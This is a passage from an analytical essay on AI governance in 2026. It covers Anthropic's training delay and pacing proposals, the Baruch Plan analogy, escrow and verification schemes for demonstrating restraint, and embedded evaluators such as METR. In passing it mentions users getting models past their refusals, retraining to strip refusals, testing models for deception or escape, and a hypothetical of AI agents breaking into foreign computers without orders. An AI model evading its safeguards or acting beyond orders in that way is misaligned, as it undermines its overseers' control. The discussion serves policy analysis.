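Amodei argued that six weeks was a long time in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But he also acknowledged that smaller research projects would continue and recover some of the lost time. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as in the previous year. At that rate, a year that included a complete six-week halt would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

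The new essay still supported restrictions on China. It backed three bills on the subject, according to Mowshowitz, and Amodei still thought that pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable. On 2 December, several Chinese experts rejected the American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises China on AI strategy, as saying that "development is paramount". He wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy rather than to hold back the technology. His position is no more disinterested than Anthropic's, since a country that is behind has good reason to oppose a slowdown that would keep it behind.

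Five days later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it was verifiable and included China. This is compatible with his November essay if he thinks the condition is unlikely to be met. He gives up very little by making this offer as long as China refuses. But China could test the offer by accepting inspections and seeing whether Anthropic and the US government would then stop.

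### Four questions about the episode

Four questions help compare these measures: who bears the burden, who decides, what other measures come with them, and whether a company seeking only an advantage would do the same.

| Measure | Who bears the cost? | Who decides? | What else is in the package? | Would a company seeking only advantage do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic, and companies that had to wait | Anthropic | Publicity and closer ties with large customers | Quite possibly |
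| September call for pacing | All frontier developers | Companies and governments | Chip restrictions on China | Yes, if it was ahead |
| White House accord | The signatories, but not much | Each company | Support for data centres | Yes |
| Leaked bill | Developers pay for audits, the public risks a late response | A court | Limits on state laws | Yes |
| Six-week delay | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic | A request for binding rules and chip controls | Less likely |
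| Pause that includes China | Everyone, if China agrees | Governments | No American pause without China | Yes, if it expected a refusal |

A company's motive for supporting restraint is best judged by what it stands to lose relative to its competitors. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Companies and governments are more likely to accept a plan that leaves their positions unchanged, but supporting such a plan is poor evidence of motive, because a leading company that cares only about its position can support it too. To be believed, a company may therefore have to do something less sensible than what it recommends to everyone, such as slowing down while its rivals don't.

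An act of Congress would answer Karpf's objection about who decides better than anything the companies can do voluntarily. Voters could remove the people who passed it, and courts could enforce it against Anthropic as well as its rivals. It would not resolve the objection for people outside the United States, who would live with the same risks but have no vote. It also would not help much if the companies wrote the bill, which is why the confidential draft damaged Anthropic's reputation more than its modest terms might suggest. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company long known for promoting safety that suddenly found itself on the defensive.

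The rest of the package is the hardest part of Anthropic's case to explain to China. Anthropic has described a good future as one in which democracies have a commanding lead in AI by 2028, so Beijing doesn't need to infer this aim from the company's spending. Amodei can reply that the lead makes it safe to slow down. If so, the need for that lead should shrink as China accepts verifiable limits of its own. He could make his claim more believable by saying which chip restrictions he would drop in return for which limits. Without such an exchange, China would have to slow down and accept permanent inferiority.

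The delay is the best evidence that Anthropic is not merely seeking an advantage, but it is not very strong evidence. If a company with a protective motive would postpone its training run with a probability of 0.5, and a company seeking only advantage would do so with a probability of 0.2, an undecided onlooker should become 71% confident that the motive is protective. But the delay was partly meant to protect the new model from theft, and any company would want that protection. If that raises the second probability to 0.4, the onlooker should be only 56% confident.

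Anthropic can still strengthen this evidence, because it has promised to wait longer if its safety work is not ready in January. Extending the delay would be expensive if OpenAI or Google had released a better model by then, and a company that cared only about its lead would have a strong incentive to conclude that the work was finished.

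## Commitments that make protective intent checkable

Anthropic's promise to wait longer if necessary leaves the decision with Anthropic. A commitment is easier to believe if others can check it, and easier still if the actor cannot cancel it alone. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to make such a commitment about them. The Soviet Union saw the offer as an attempt to keep the American monopoly.

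### The Baruch Plan

American officials had reason to think their monopoly would be short. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the bomb, recounts that two senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. They thought only an international agreement against secret research and surprise attack could provide security after that. Their view shaped a March 1946 government report, written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and the official offer developed from that report.

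The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, inspect the rest and promote peaceful uses. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

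A government that wanted only safety had good reason to put its own disarmament last. Nobody had yet inspected another country's nuclear industry, and if the United States scrapped its bombs while another state secretly built one, that state would have the monopoly instead. But a government that wanted dominance would have chosen the same order, because it could keep its bombs for as long as it found fault with the inspections. If it expected a refusal, it could make the offer without expecting to give anything up, much like a company that offers to pause if China does.

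Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, a treaty that would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy their existing stocks within three months. He said little about inspection. The Soviet Union did not present a plan for controlling nuclear materials until June 1947, according to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

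Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk. The table shows roughly what each would have had if the deal had collapsed halfway.

| | American order: inspect first | Soviet order: disarm first |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its bombs, and a good idea of where Soviet mines and laboratories were | No bombs, but the factories and knowledge to make more |
| Soviet Union | No bombs and few nuclear secrets | No bombs, but a secret programme under way |

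Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an article sympathetic to the Soviet side, stresses that the plan provided for majority votes outside the Security Council, and that the United States could count on the majority. The United States also weakened its case that summer. It exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in July, and in August Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain.

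A gradual exchange might have divided the risk more evenly. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (March 1946) already allowed for disclosing American information in stages, at four or more points. But bombs are harder to divide than information. The United States had about nine of them in mid-1946, and a cut from nine to six would have done little to reassure Soviet leaders. The cut from one to none would have mattered a great deal, but any cautious schedule would have left it until the end.

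Better terms might also have made no difference. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

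*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If AI follows the same pattern, a leading state has its best chance of an agreement before its lead becomes decisive, while it is still vulnerable to its rivals.

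### Promises that must outlast a shift in power

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) looks for ways the United States could convince rivals that, if it gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI, it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival. Patell and Guest recommend this for America's own sake, because a rival that expects to be trampled may attack first. They concentrate on the government, although companies build the AI, partly because foreign governments may see little difference between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, an AI company based in London, as an extension of American power.

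Two problems make this kind of promise unusually hard to believe. The first, Patell and Guest's power shift problem, is that how an actor behaves while others can punish it is a poor guide to how it will behave once they can't. The second is that fixed penalties shrink relative to a growing economy. A fine worth 5% of national income would hurt any country now, but if AI made the economy ten times larger, the same fine would be only 0.5% of national income.

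The type shift problem is that the actor's motives may change. Elections bring in new people, and holding great power may change those who stay. The usual models of costly signals assume that a state's motives are fixed. If motives can change, a signal that reveals a protective motive in 2026 may reveal little about the state's motives in 2030.

Sunk costs cannot demonstrate restraint under these conditions, much as burning money cannot between ordinary rivals. An aggressive state approaching a decisive advantage wants to avoid a preventive attack even more than a restrained one does, because it also expects to gain from dominating the others. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would, so the cost cannot separate the two. Costs paid in instalments, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason.

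Tying hands is better in principle, because only a government that breaks its word suffers for it. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Other governments mostly punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, and a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think that even a dominant country would have some reason to keep its word, since it may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

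### Deposits in escrow

They see more promise in reducible costs, which a state pays at the start and recovers if it behaves well. An independent third party would hold money, AI chips or other assets in escrow, and the United States would forfeit them if it trampled a rival's interests. Even an aggressive government would then have a material reason to keep its promise, whatever voters think.

In an invented example, the government would gain 100 from abuse, and the third party would succeed in enforcing the forfeiture half the time. The government would then expect to lose half of its escrow deposit, so the deposit must be at least 200 to cancel the gain. In general, the deposit must be at least the gain divided by the chance of enforcement.

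The government may be unable to deposit enough. Powerful AI would increase the gain from abuse, and it might help the government steal its assets back from escrow, which would lower the chance of enforcement. If the gain rose to 1,000 and the chance of enforcement fell to 10%, the escrow would have to hold 10,000. A state can't deposit more than it owns, and Congress would be unlikely to approve depositing even a small fraction of that.

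Patell and Guest suggest partial remedies. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time. The deposit could grow with the American economy. It could also include things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

The parties would also have to agree when the United States gets its deposit back. If they simply set a date, an aggressive government could wait for it and attack the next day. One solution is to keep the assets in escrow indefinitely but let the owner use them. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and run them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Another solution is to set the expiry date well after American AI passes an agreed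 level of ability, which would give rivals a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

A deposit too small to stop a determined aggressor can still be worth making. With the same 50% chance of enforcement, an escrow of 60 would deter any government that expected to gain less than 30. Rivals don't need complete reassurance either, because they are unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would then trample them. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 50%, 50% and 60%, for an overall danger of 15%, and would attack only if the danger were above 10%. To avoid an attack, the United States would need to lower the rival's last estimate from 60% to 40%, but it wouldn't need to prove that its intentions are good.

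Some reassurances could backfire, however. If the Pentagon announced new rules for AI-designed weapons, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were coming.

### Removing the option

A state might instead make trampling impossible for itself, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. It could build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for trampling, even when their own operators ask. Similarly, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987 building weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

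If rivals were sure that such a guarantee would hold, they would no longer have reason to fear trampling, but nobody knows how to build one. Users still get AI models to do things that developers have forbidden. A system that refuses to design weapons might still make discoveries in ordinary physics or biology that people could use to build them. And because AI helps to develop its successors, each system would have to pass the guarantee on to the next. If engineers did find a way to make a rule permanent, they would be unable to correct it if they had chosen it badly.

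A more modest step is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. The government could still have the rule removed, but if it had promised a public procedure for changes, it would have to remove the rule openly or break that promise too.

### What verification must show

Even a working guarantee would not reassure an adversary that couldn't check it. The adversary would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about are as the United States describes them, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about.

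Checking known systems is difficult because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to remove its refusals. Inspectors would need to know that the model they tested is the same one the government is using. Ruling out hidden systems may require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country, in case someone is training a model in a secret data centre.

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that checking only what a state declares is not enough. During the 1980s they regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a large secret programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work, but only in states that accept it.

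Rivals gain little from better checks on known systems if they still suspect there are hidden ones. Suppose a rival is 90% confident that the known systems are as declared but only 60% confident that no others exist. If the two judgements are independent, it should be 54% confident that both are true. Perfect inspection of the known systems would raise that to only 60%.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

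Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to employees, so they can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

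Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is also paying Accenture, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on this one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want the technology to look safe.

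The arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

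Anthropic compares these researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may not accomplish much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are deceiving their developers, wants companies to make specific safety claims that evaluators can confirm or refute.

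### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

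METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was not very certain, and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

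In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than double. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and included a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

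The public statement may have been true, but it was more reassuring than the private one, and only someone who had read both could have noticed the difference. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

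Readers still have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

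Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Openness and restraint do conflict here, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help careless developers and make the slowdown Amodei wants harder to achieve. But it would also help Anthropic's competitors, so a company that cared only about its lead would have removed the same material. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

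When the evidence is secret, outsiders can at least check whether the evaluator ever publishes findings that embarrass the company. METR's companion review included findings that embarrassed Anthropic. Its main finding, rapid acceleration, is a less clear example because it supports Amodei's argument for pacing and may also impress investors shortly before Anthropic sells shares.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warned in September about relying on evaluators' private judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards that way. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. They will find it hard to develop one if they can't see one another's evidence.

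People who don't build AI could see the full evidence without giving a competitor much help. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could examine the same material and say whether it agrees with METR. Neither step would do much to reassure the Chinese government, which has little reason to trust an American non-profit or a committee of Congress. Chinese inspectors would want to see the evidence for themselves, and some of the evidence that would reassure them most could also help Chinese companies catch up.

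### Taking the decision out of the actor's hands

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Evaluators might help outsiders judge whether that point had come, but the company would still decide whether to stop. Several proposals in Congress would give such decisions to the government instead.

None of these proposals was law in early December. According to "The strongest AI bills yet" (2026), a Transformer article, three major ones would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's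 revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

A rule about release doesn't cover a company's use of a model in its own research, which can begin long before the company sells it. METR studied this internal use, which is also how a company might build up a decisive lead. Limits on the growth of capabilities would apply to it, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier pace, it will advance as much in those 18 months as it used to in three years.

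Such laws would do little to reassure China, because the government that could block a model would also want to win the race. It might let its own military use models that it bars customers from using.

Congress could restrain the government too. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult it before any first strike, since presidents have ordered limited attacks without its approval in Libya, Syria and Iran. The requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, which might exclude an attack by AI systems that involves no soldiers and ends within hours. Congress would also have to close the exceptions that let presidents keep most of its members uninformed about covert action, perhaps indefinitely.

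Other countries may accept limits more readily if they share in the benefits. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together withhold essential inputs, such as chips, from states that stayed out. Sharing would give other states less to lose from the leading state's advantage, though it would not prove that the leading state was restrained. What the leader shares also matters, because a country can keep using chips after a quarrel, whereas the leader could cut off remote access to a model. Critics object that a club of advanced states could divide the world much as the nuclear treaties did.

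The United States and China have taken one small step together. Amodei's essay welcomes the White House's move, around a Chinese state visit in September, to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Each government would still make its own decisions, and either could lie to the other on a call. The hotline is useful when both sides want to avoid a mistake, for example if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers without orders and Beijing had to decide whether this was an attack. An early call would be more convincing if the caller also sent records that Chinese engineers could compare with their own. But the other side might not take the call. In February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call with its defence minister after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.
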